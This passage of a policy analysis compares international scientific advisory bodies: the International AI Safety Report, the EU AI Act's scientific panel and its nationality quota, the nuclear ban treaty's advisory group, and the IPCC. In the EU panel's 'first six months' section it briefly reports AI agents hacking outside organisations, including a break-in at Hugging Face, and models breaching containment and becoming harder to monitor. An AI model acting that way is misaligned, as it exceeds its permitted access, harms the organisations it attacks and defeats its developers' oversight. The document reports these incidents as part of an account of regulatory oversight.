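The Trump administration did not immediately withdraw from the panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listed Warren, a deputy general counsel, as a panel member six months after Trump took office. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as did Bengio and colleagues in the November update, although they may have reused the figure.

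At the launch in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final report, and said American officials had commented on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so the reason is unknown. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, and it voted against the UN panel nine days after the launch. Its refusal is therefore at least as likely to reflect a general retreat from international bodies as an objection to the text.

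It is unclear what there was to sign, since the 2024 rules mention no signature and every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. But a state's name on the list looks like support. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), described the report as "backed by" the panel of nominees. A government that wanted to stay out of international work on AI risk therefore had some reason to remove its name.

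Scientists at American universities continued to contribute to the report. Nine of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio work at American universities, compared with 12 of 30 for the 2025 edition. Seven of the 24 senior advisers also do, including the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley. These counts are by workplace, not nationality. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. OpenAI had not been on the list a year earlier.

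China is almost the reverse case. Its government kept a nominee, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have been senior advisers to all three editions. But none of the 33 writers works at a Chinese university. The closest to an exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company reviewed the next one.

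The disclaimer applies to China as well, so nominating an expert does not mean that China endorses the findings. The state-run newspaper China Daily did respond favorably to parts of the 2026 edition, stressing its attention to China's AI Safety Governance Framework and to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

### What governments do with the report

Nominees' second job is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit for the country's AI experts. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the findings for the public and names Australia's representative, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that contributed. India's technology minister wrote in a foreword to the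 2026 edition that he hoped the report would help shape national strategies.

Singapore's nominee came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Two of the agency's staff helped coordinate the writing of *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a paper that came out of an April 2025 conference on AI safety. Sören Mindermann, the Safety Report's scientific lead, also coordinated it.

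These examples are weak evidence of influence. Governments have publicised the report and worked with its scientists, but none of the examples is a law or government decision based on its findings. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Transformer, Bengio said he expected no treaties at the Delhi summit, but that such events help countries coordinate informally.

### What the missing nominee cost

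The United States' withdrawal probably did little harm to the science in the 2026 edition. Warren held a legal post, and American officials had already commented on drafts. She might have passed on more comments from technical staff in her department, but American universities and companies could provide expert criticism without her.

By withdrawing its nominee, the United States lost the one official whose task was to explain the findings in Washington. American writers can still brief Congress or the White House, but only as private scientists, whom the administration can easily ignore.

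Other governments lost information about the US government's views. If the American nominee had stayed and disagreed with a finding, the 2024 rules would have let her record her disagreement. Now outsiders cannot tell whether American officials dispute anything in the report or just did not want their country's name on it. The American vote against the UN panel left the same uncertainty.

The Safety Report could continue after the US withdrawal because its chair, not governments, appoints the writers. If each nominee had written part of the text, the report would also have lost an American contribution. One edition is not much of a test, however, because the United States seems to have left only when the work was nearly done. The next edition will show whether scientists who depend on federal grants and companies that depend on federal contracts still take part when their government has stayed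 out from the start.

### Complaints about who was chosen

The UK government chose Bengio as chair, and he chose the authors. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank that praised the project for accomplishing a great deal in a short time, called it "the UK-led report". Bengio is well known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a sceptic may suspect that he picked people who agree with him. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, is a senior adviser, while Yann LeCun, the most prominent scientist to dismiss them, does not appear among the contributors.

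The rules, however, call for experts "across a breadth of views", and the list of names partly reflects this. Arvind Narayanan was an adviser and Sayash Kapoor a writer for both full editions. Both are at Princeton and argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. The interim edition reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. I think the suspicion still has some basis, because Bengio decides how the text presents such disagreements.

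The interim edition drew on a narrow range of reviewers, and the only organisations it thanked were British. Computer Weekly reported that the final version would also take evidence from industry and civil society. Bengio's team did this, and by 2026 the reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and NASSCOM, an Indian industry association. Companies can now comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decide which comments to accept.

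The range of states has not widened in the same way. The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but no country has joined since the first list. Russia, Pakistan and South Africa have never had a nominee, and only three of the 29 states are African. The UN panel partly addresses this complaint, since its members come from at least eight African countries, according to the list IISD published.

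### Bengio's two roles

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and explained that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. They published this explanation nine days before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, so the panel had no chance to agree to the division of labour.

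Like the Safety Report, the UN panel addresses frontier risks. Its first report covers seven domains, ranging from health and education to security and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). At the report's launch, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both bodies also deal with the economy and human autonomy. In practice, the UN panel covers the Safety Report's few risks in less depth, along with many other topics.

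Bengio can settle the wording of the Safety Report alone, but he has much less power at the UN, where he is one of two co-chairs and cannot do so.

Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian member of the UN panel, has been a senior adviser to all three editions of the Safety Report, and Hoda Heidari, another panel member, helped write the first two. Mila, which provides part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says that several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's work. The UN's nominee on the July 2025 list was Amandeep Gill, the head of the UN digital technology office that now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

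When the two bodies agree that safeguards are lagging behind capabilities, a government should therefore not count this as two independent confirmations. Both review much the same published research, so they would probably agree on some points even if they shared no personnel. The shared personnel also mean that an attack on Bengio's impartiality would damage both reports.

He has given opponents some material for such an attack. Speaking to Transformer as a researcher and not as chair, he said it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI, and he compared it to the management of nuclear risks. Scientists are entitled to political opinions, but a government that opposes any such agreement may not accept the separation between his roles, and he would lead both assessments.

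## The EU AI Act's scientific panel and its quota for third-country nationals

Yoshua Bengio also sits on a third panel. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its 60 members to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. At least 48 of them must be citizens of the EU or three associated countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for people from elsewhere, including Bengio, who is Canadian. Unlike the UN panel and the Safety Report, which only review evidence, this panel can issue alerts about a particular company's model.

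### A European law for mostly American companies

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate these companies, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Many of the companies most affected are American. Soares names six companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in full: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, which is the only European company of the six.

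The United States had no vote on the Act, so its position is similar to that of a state outside a treaty whose parties have decided to regulate that state's companies. The main difference is that a treaty binds states, and its parties would need their own laws to reach a foreign developer, while the EU already has such a law. An American developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers.

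### How the quota works

Article 68 of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*) requires the Commission to choose experts who know the field, work carefully and are independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The experts may not take instructions from anyone. The article's only requirement on nationality is "fair gender and geographical representation", and it leaves the details to the Commission.

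*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel's membership. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The European Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Nationals of these 30 states must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, so third-country nationals can hold at most 12 seats on a full panel of 60.

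The quota sets a maximum but no minimum, so the Commission could have appointed no outsiders. The regulation also doesn't limit how many of the 12 may come from one country. The Commission's web page on the panel mentions a maximum of three nationals per country, but the regulation applies that maximum only to the 30 insider states. As worded, the regulation allows all 12 outsiders to be American, whereas the UN panel admits no more than two Americans.

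Nationals of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway do not count as third-country nationals under the quota. Their states have no vote in EU lawmaking but belong to the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to them. Switzerland belongs with them to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the Economic Area, so Swiss nationals do count as third-country nationals. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), blurred this distinction by reserving 80% of the places for nationals of "EU or EFTA" states, a description that includes Switzerland.

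The Commission said it admitted third-country nationals because of "the importance of introducing diverse perspectives". It did not cite a shortage of experts in the EU or claim that foreign members would make the panel's advice more persuasive abroad. It also did not explain why it set the quota at a fifth.

### What outsiders can do with their votes

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue one if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It may also issue one if a model seems to meet the legal test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. After an alert, the Commission can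 demand documents, test the model and require changes. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which adds duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

An alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote, so a panel of 60 needs 31 in favour. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unless the panel's rules of procedure count silence as consent, which the regulation allows.

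A request for information from a developer has a lower threshold. The rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, needs authorisation from one-third of the members, or 20 people. Three members are enough to ask the chair for a public hearing with outside groups.

| Action | Members needed | Insiders needed if 12 outsiders agree | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing | 3 | 0 | The chair |
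| Request information from a developer | 20 | 8 | The AI Office |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | 19 | The AI Office, which can close the alert without acting |

The 12 third-country experts can therefore do very little alone, and they cannot block much either. If all 12 opposed an alert, the other 48 members could still issue it with 31 votes, just under two-thirds of their total. The 12 are also unlikely to vote as a bloc, since they come from countries with little in common.

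A panel member's assigned role matters more than their vote. The Commission appoints the rapporteur and two contributors for each task, after consulting the chair. If the AI Office agrees to request documents from a developer, only these three people may see them. An American rapporteur could therefore read company files that 57 other members could not. The Commission may also choose a member to test a model on its behalf. Third-country nationals are not barred from any of these roles under the regulation, but the Commission must consider "security concerns" when it assigns tasks. It could use this provision to keep a Chinese or American citizen, for example, away from a sensitive file without a formal ban.

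### Who holds the outsiders' seats

The European Commission publishes the names and nationalities of all 60 members, 11 of whom are third-country nationals. Canada has two (Yoshua Bengio and Jassi Pannu), as do the United States (Miles Brundage and Michael Chen) and the United Kingdom (Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton). Australia (Cassidy Nelson), China (Zhijing Jin), Egypt (Sahar Abdelnabi), Switzerland (Vincent Lenders) and Ukraine (Maksym Andriushchenko) have one each. Nelson may have joined late, because Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, published after the appointments, does not name her. But that article lists only 59 names for 60 members, so it may have missed one.

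The Commission has filled all but one of the places open to third-country nationals, which suggests that it wanted foreign expertise and that the quota may already be close to excluding people it would like to appoint. Americans and Chinese together hold three of the 60 seats, or 5%, half their share of the UN panel.

The other 49 members come from all 27 EU states, Iceland and Norway, with none from Liechtenstein. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum.

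As on the UN panel, citizenship is a poor guide to where members work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research institute, announced the selection of three of the third-country nationals: Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Jin. Bengio is based in Montreal. Of the three Italians, Alessandro Abate is at Oxford, Lorenzo Pacchiardi is at Cambridge, and only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. If the quota were based on workplace, Abate and Pacchiardi would count as third-country experts and the three researchers in Germany as EU experts. The Commission seems to accept experts who work outside the EU, since Abate is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

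### A quota without a quarrel

There are no reports of any member state, company or American official objecting to the quota or to any of the foreign members. A committee of member-state representatives examined the draft regulation, and the Commission recorded that the final text was in line with the committee's opinion. Individual governments may have had doubts, but they did not stop the Commission from opening a fifth of the seats to third-country nationals.

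American silence about the panel is more surprising, because the Trump administration has loudly attacked the EU's digital rules. Soares recounts that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation of AI out of concern for innovation.

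The United States voted against a UN panel that cannot make recommendations, but has apparently ignored an EU panel that can trigger action against American companies. One likely reason is that the UN vote forced every delegation to decide whether to take a position, while the Commission could appoint its experts without consulting Washington. American officials may also be worried about fines rather than about who advises the Commission. If so, they could take an interest in the panel's members once one of its alerts leads to a penalty.

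### The first six months

The European Commission opened applications for the panel on 16 June 2025 and announced the members almost a year later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members proposed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is Irish, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who is Belgian, as vice-chair, though nothing in the regulation prevents a third-country national from holding either post.

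The panel soon had a difficult subject to consider. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. By October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

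The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and discussed the loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

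The panel helped to write questions that two companies received, which is more direct influence than either the UN panel or the Safety Report has yet been shown to have. The AI Office invited this help and was already sending requests of its own, so the panel does not seem to have needed the votes of 20 members. No qualified alert has been reported. The public cannot tell which members suggested which questions, or whether the 11 third-country nationals made a difference.

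The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their first work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Most of that work has not started yet.

Unlike the UN panel, the EU can demand documents from a foreign developer and have experts from its own member states read them. It therefore needs third-country experts much more for their ability to interpret the material than for their access to it.

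### Passports and employers

The EU guards the panel against foreign influence with a quota that limits the number of foreign citizens and conflict-of-interest rules that restrict ties to AI companies. Only the conflict-of-interest rules do much to protect the panel from foreign developers.

Of the four UN panel members at large American technology companies, only the Ethiopian would count toward the EU quota for third-country nationals. The EU panel's conflict-of-interest rules would exclude all four, because a member may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The same rule would bar a French employee of Mistral.

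The ban covers only current ties, so Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, could still join. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets separate rules for past jobs. Candidates had to declare any job or consultancy in the field from the previous five years, and any research money that they or their institution had received from an interested company. They also had to declare investments of more than €10,000 in any one such company and relevant interests of their close family.

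The Commission decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and can then reject the candidate or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The General Assembly had no such remedy when Ukraine objected to the Russian member of the UN panel. The Commission also publishes each member's declaration, as Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN to do.

These rules leave much to the Commission's judgement. A professor whose laboratory depends on grants from an American developer may serve if officials see no conflict of interest. If she were Dutch, she would not count towards the quota for third-country nationals.

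The quota can limit the influence of foreign governments. An American or Chinese official may find it easier to put pressure on a fellow citizen, but the panel's 49 members who are not third-country nationals can outvote anyone who gives way. This protection is partial, because a European living in California may have as much to fear from the US government as an American does. The quota probably does more for the panel's legitimacy, since nearly every country that applies the Act has a citizen on it.

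The quota leaves 60 members eligible to vote on an alert, but each member whom the Commission excludes because of a conflict of interest makes a majority harder to reach. If ten members had to stand aside in a case about OpenAI, an alert would apparently still need 31 votes, from only 50 people. Strict conflict rules could therefore protect a developer from an alert, unless the panel's rules of procedure leave excluded members out of the count.

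## The nuclear ban treaty's scientific group and experts from nuclear-armed states

The EU has leverage over American developers because they want to sell in Europe. Parties to a treaty often have no such leverage over states that stay out, and none of the three AI panels advises the parties to a treaty. The closest existing match to a frontier AI treaty without the United States is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Yet at least two of the 15 scientists appointed to advise its parties came from an American university, and one of them is a co-chair.

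### Why the parties needed outside help

In 2017, 122 states agreed the text of the nuclear ban treaty, which entered into force in January 2021, according to *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty* (2025) by the group's co-chairs, Lewis and Mian. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing and using nuclear weapons, threatening to use them, and stationing them on another state's territory. By November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

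No party has nuclear weapons, so the treaty's rules on eliminating them have not yet been used. A nuclear-armed state could destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them by a deadline. In both cases, the parties must name an international authority to check that the weapons are gone. They are therefore preparing to inspect nuclear weapons programmes, though almost none of them has run one. The exception is South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. *SPIA Researchers Named to Pioneering U.N. Nuclear Treaty Scientific Advisory Group*, by Durso, quotes Moritz Kütt, a member of the scientific group, as saying that disarmament verification "has mostly relied on expertise in nuclear-armed states".

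The group also advises on the harm that nuclear weapons cause, and some parties know things about that harm that outsiders do not. Britain and the United States carried out more than 30 nuclear tests in what is now Kiribati, a Pacific island state that belongs to the treaty.

### Any nationality, but preferably a supporter

The parties created the group at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. The TPNW Meeting of States Parties' *Institutionalizing scientific and technical advice for the effective implementation of the Treaty* (2022) sets out the group's terms of reference and draws on the chemical weapons treaty's scientific board and other precedents. Any party may nominate one or more experts. After consulting the parties, the president of their meeting appoints up to 15 of the nominees, taking into account the nominees' scientific fields, gender and geography. Members serve as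 individuals and receive no salary.

A party may nominate a citizen of any state, and no rule limits how many members may come from one country. The nominee's own government has no formal way to stop the nomination.

The terms are much more selective about opinions. The president must give preference to people who are "supportive of the objectives of the Treaty" and take account of their past work for disarmament. The draft decision in the same paper also asked nominees to explain in writing how they would make a substantial difference to the group and the treaty. Support for the treaty is not a requirement, so a president could appoint a sceptic, but only if a party had nominated one. The three AI panels have no comparable test.

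Unlike the rules of the UN and EU panels on AI, the terms do not require members to disclose their financial or professional interests. They did not oblige Kütt, for example, to disclose that New Zealand, a party, had funded a project with Kütt on which parts of a nuclear weapons programme a state would have to eliminate. New Zealand was co-chairing the parties' working group on the same subject at the time. The other parties learned of the funding when New Zealand's delegate chose to mention it at their 2025 meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. Nothing suggests that the funding biased Kütt's work.

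### The 15 members

Juan Ramón de la Fuente, a Mexican diplomat who presided over the parties' second meeting, appointed the members in February 2023. The official list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes their names but not their nationalities or the states that nominated them. Durso reports that TPNW states nominated Kütt and the two Princeton scientists, Zia Mian and Sébastien Philippe, but does not say which ones. The UN does publish the nationality of each AI panel member.

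| Member | Workplace | Is that country a party? |
|---|---|---|
| Zia Mian (co-chair) | Princeton University, United States | No |
| Sébastien Philippe | Princeton University, United States (in 2023) | No |
| Moritz Kütt | Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, University of Hamburg, Germany; visiting researcher at Princeton in 2023 | No |
| Patricia Lewis (co-chair) | Independent consultant, Cork, Ireland (in 2025) | Yes |
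| A K M Raushan Kabir Zoardar, André Johann Buys, Bashillah Bt. Baharuddin, Bwarenaba Kautu, Erlan Batyrbekov, Gerardo Suárez Reynoso, Ivana Nikolic Hughes, Jans Fromow-Guerra, Kouamé Rémi Adjoumani, Noël Francis Stott, Petra Seibert | Not on the official list | – |

At least three of the 15 members worked in non-party states, two of them in a nuclear-armed one. The official list does not allow a count by nationality, since members may work outside their country of citizenship. The count by workplace probably understates how much the group draws on institutions in nuclear-armed states. Lewis, for example, works in Ireland but was formerly research director for international security at Chatham House, a London think tank.

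Princeton scientists also helped to design the treaty's advisory group and still help to run it, although the United States rejects the treaty. Mian was one of a handful of scientists whom the negotiators invited to address them in 2017. Two years later, he, Philippe and their colleague Tamara Patton proposed a scientific body for the treaty in an article. Mian and Philippe's research programme now supports the group's meetings and work, together with UNODA. This support is useful for parties with little money, but it also makes them depend on a university that the American government could put under pressure.

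Experts can also help the group without being members. By 2025 it had recruited 24 scientists to a pilot network, which it plans to expand, and it regularly invites other researchers to brief it. New Zealand funded reports on verification written by Nick Ritchie, who is not a member and works at the University of York in Britain, a nuclear-armed state.

### Verification without secrets

The parties want scientists from nuclear-armed states in the group, even though these scientists cannot lawfully share their states' weapons secrets with it. The verification method that New Zealand's delegate described at the 2025 meeting helps explain why. Experts at Princeton and the UN's disarmament research institute developed it so that a state could prove it had disarmed without revealing how its weapons work.

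The disarming state first declares how much fissile material it has, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a nuclear explosion. It moves all of this material into a secure area monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then opens the rest of its weapons complex, and inspectors confirm that no warheads or fissile material remain there. The state dismantles its own warheads on an agreed timetable. As it dilutes and disposes of the material, inspectors measure the quantities and compare them with the original declaration, without needing to see the design of a warhead.

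No state has disarmed under the treaty, so the method has not been tested on a real arsenal. It depends heavily on an honest first declaration, or on inspectors finding anything the state left out. New Zealand's delegate argued that a state that had chosen to give up its weapons would want to prove it, so inspectors would get more cooperation than they did in the Cold War. A government that expects its rivals to cheat may find this too optimistic.

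Princeton contributed a procedure that other scientists can check, rather than inside knowledge of the American arsenal. The parties to a frontier AI treaty could also get this kind of help from American academics, though probably not a company's test results on an unreleased model.

### From a recommendation to a UN panel

The group's clearest influence on a decision began with its main report to the parties' second meeting (Scientific Advisory Group, 2023). According to Lewis and Mian, the group recommended that the parties ask the UN General Assembly for an independent study of nuclear war. The study would cover how a war would affect the climate, environment and society over the following weeks to decades. It could examine, for example, whether damage to food, energy and health systems would set off further crises. The UN had published its last such study in 1989.

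The parties took the proposal to the General Assembly in 2024, and it passed with only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against it. In July 2025 the UN set up a 21-member panel, which is due to report in 2027. Lewis and Mian do not give the three governments' reasons. They also do not name the panel's members, so their account does not show whether any come from those three states.

The other six nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, did not vote against the study, although all six have refused to join the treaty that the idea came from. They evidently objected less to gathering evidence than to a ban. In February 2026, by contrast, the United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel. A different president was in office during the 2024 vote on the study, so the contrast may reflect a change in Washington more than a difference between nuclear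 weapons and AI.

It is harder to tell how much credit the group deserves. Lewis and Mian are describing their own group's success, and by their account the idea of a new UN study is about a decade old. Mian argued for one in a newsletter for UN disarmament diplomats in October 2024. But the idea had made no progress for years, and the General Assembly acted on it about a year after the group put it to the parties. The group seems to have added a route to governments that could propose a resolution, which no scientist can do. Mian works in a non-party state, but that was no obstacle because the parties proposed the resolution.

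The link between advice and decision is clearer here than it has been so far for the UN's AI panel or the International AI Safety Report. However, the decision was to commission more research, and no nuclear-armed state had to change its policy.

The new panel has since taken its work to an audience that includes the ban treaty's opponents. In April 2026 it consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026), alongside a conference of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which France, Russia and the United Kingdom belong.

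### The case against choosing supporters

Because the parties prefer to appoint supporters, a government that relies on nuclear weapons can easily answer the scientific group's claims about their dangers by saying that its members already wanted the weapons abolished. The preference may also affect the findings, since 15 people who favour abolition could overlook a weakness in an estimate that a defender of nuclear deterrence would spot.

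Critics can also point to the group's public statements. On 6 August 2025, 80 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, it called on scientists to act to end the nuclear era and supported a 1995 appeal for them to stop work on new nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, the parties praised the group's network for helping to promote wider membership of the treaty, according to the TPNW Meeting of States Parties' *Rapport de la troisième Réunion des États Parties au Traité* (2025). A government that does not want to join could reasonably see the network as part of a campaign.

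The preference also affects which scientists from outside states get in. Mian is a fellow of the American Physical Society, which gave him an award in 2019, so other physicists respect his work. But according to UNODA's biography, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British pressure group, also named him one of its "60 faces". He works in New Jersey, but that is unlikely to make American officials who believe in deterrence trust him more. One hope is that outside experts will persuade people at home, but a rule that favours supporters tends to select experts whose governments already disagree with them.

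Defenders of the rule can answer that it is acceptable for a treaty's advisers to share its aim. The parties have already decided to ban nuclear weapons and want help carrying out that decision, much as a public health agency wants doctors who care about preventing disease. Someone who thought the treaty a mistake might put little effort into cleaning up a test site or working out how to verify that a warhead has been eliminated. Wanting abolition also does not commit a scientist to any particular estimate of how much soot a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere.

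This answer is convincing for advice on how to carry out the treaty, but much less so for evidence meant to persuade states outside it. The group's 2025 working paper contains both. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) summarises it for delegates and campaigners. The group recommended that the parties' scientists learn to model the effects of nuclear weapons and help Kiribati study its contamination, which the parties can do without anyone else's agreement. But it also suggested that they consider calling for limits on military exercises involving nuclear weapons, and for a halt to such exercises in regions in crisis. Only the nuclear-armed states and their allies could carry out those ideas, and they had no part in choosing the group's members.

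The UN study partly avoids this problem. The group would have struggled to convince governments outside the treaty about the effects of nuclear war. By asking for a separate panel under the General Assembly, it passed the question to a body that those governments had at least been able to vote on. The 2027 report will test whether this leads them to take the findings more seriously.

### How nuclear-armed states have responded

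Nuclear-armed states have mostly stayed away from the treaty and its advisers. States outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers, and 31 did so in March 2025, including Switzerland and the US ally Australia. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was listed as a party or observer, so they had no delegates there when the co-chairs presented the group's latest findings. The nearest thing to an official reaction to the group's work is the vote on the UN study, which three of the nine opposed. By then, the parties had adopted the proposal for the study as their own.

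The preference for supporters is not to blame for this. The nuclear-armed states had stayed out of the treaty for more than five years before the group had any members. A group that included defenders of deterrence might have received the same treatment. The UN's AI panel had two American members and still did not win American support. The preference may have reduced the group's credibility in nuclear-armed states, but the group had little there to begin with.

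The nuclear-armed states have also not moved their policies in the direction the group recommends. UA.News quoted the president of the UN General Assembly as saying that more than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The scientists seem to have been free to take part. All 15 original members, including Mian and Philippe, were still in the group in autumn 2025, more than two and a half years after their appointment, so any pressure from governments that reject the treaty had not made them leave. But their work draws on published research, and a government might be less tolerant of a citizen who drew on experience in its weapons laboratories to advise on the treaty.

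### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties appointed the group only until the treaty's first Review Conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The conference had to decide whether to renew the group's mandate, possibly for a longer period, and whether to change its terms of reference. The members' terms were due to expire on the conference's final day, 4 December.

Preparations had begun almost two years earlier. Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025) proposed that the parties examine the group's role, composition, duration and funding. In March 2025 they agreed to a consultation led by Mexico. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* describes the review as covering both the mandate and the terms of reference, so the preference for supporters was open to change. States that had signed but not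 ratified the treaty could take part, as could the group's members. The decision gave no such role to states that had not signed or ratified it, including the nuclear-armed ones.

Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said states would also discuss aid for victims, damaged environments and priorities for the next few years. Delegations stressed the need for progress on verifying disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Verification is the subject on which the parties most need scientific help, so they had a good reason to keep the group.

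On the morning of 4 December the conference was still in session, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), and there were no reports of a decision on the group's mandate or membership. Without a renewal, the treaty would lose its scientific advisers that day. If the parties renew the group, they can also decide how long members serve, which the 2022 terms left to the conference.

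## American scientists in the IPCC after the US withdrawal

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, lost a powerful member, whereas nuclear-armed states never joined the ban treaty or supported its scientific group. The United States attended every IPCC session from 1988 to 2024 and supplied more authors than any other country. It stopped taking part in February 2025 and announced its withdrawal in January 2026, but more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts still work for the panel.

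Scientists disagreed at first about whether the IPCC could function without the United States. Benjamin Horton, then director of the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told The Japan Times (2025) that "Without the U.S., the IPCC fails", because the country provided more money, staff, data and modelling than all others combined. Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University, who has worked on every IPCC assessment, thought the panel could do its scientific work without the American government, according to Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out* (2025). The evidence so far from the author teams fits Gurney's view, but the panel's finances lend some support to Horton's warning.

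### Who decides, who writes and who nominates

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Delegates of its 195 member governments meet in a plenary and decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up all the others.

For each assessment, the plenary agrees a chapter outline, a timetable and a budget. Hundreds of unpaid scientists then review the published research in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Coordinating lead authors organise a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with outside comments.

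Governments return at the end to approve a summary for policymakers, often after long arguments over wording. Once they adopt it, all governments treat the findings as an agreed factual basis, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that observes the sessions, describes this approval as "a line of accountability".

Governments and observer organisations, which include universities registered with the panel, can nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of elected scientists led by the chair, selects the authors from these nominees. For the seventh assessment, now under way, it appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC. The IPCC also checked them for conflicts of interest.

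Each government usually screens its own country's candidates before the IPCC considers them. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, said that some governments just collect CVs, while others favour candidates who are friendly to them (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*). He called nomination by an observer organisation a "workaround". The nuclear ban treaty's scientific advisory group does not take nominations from observer organisations.

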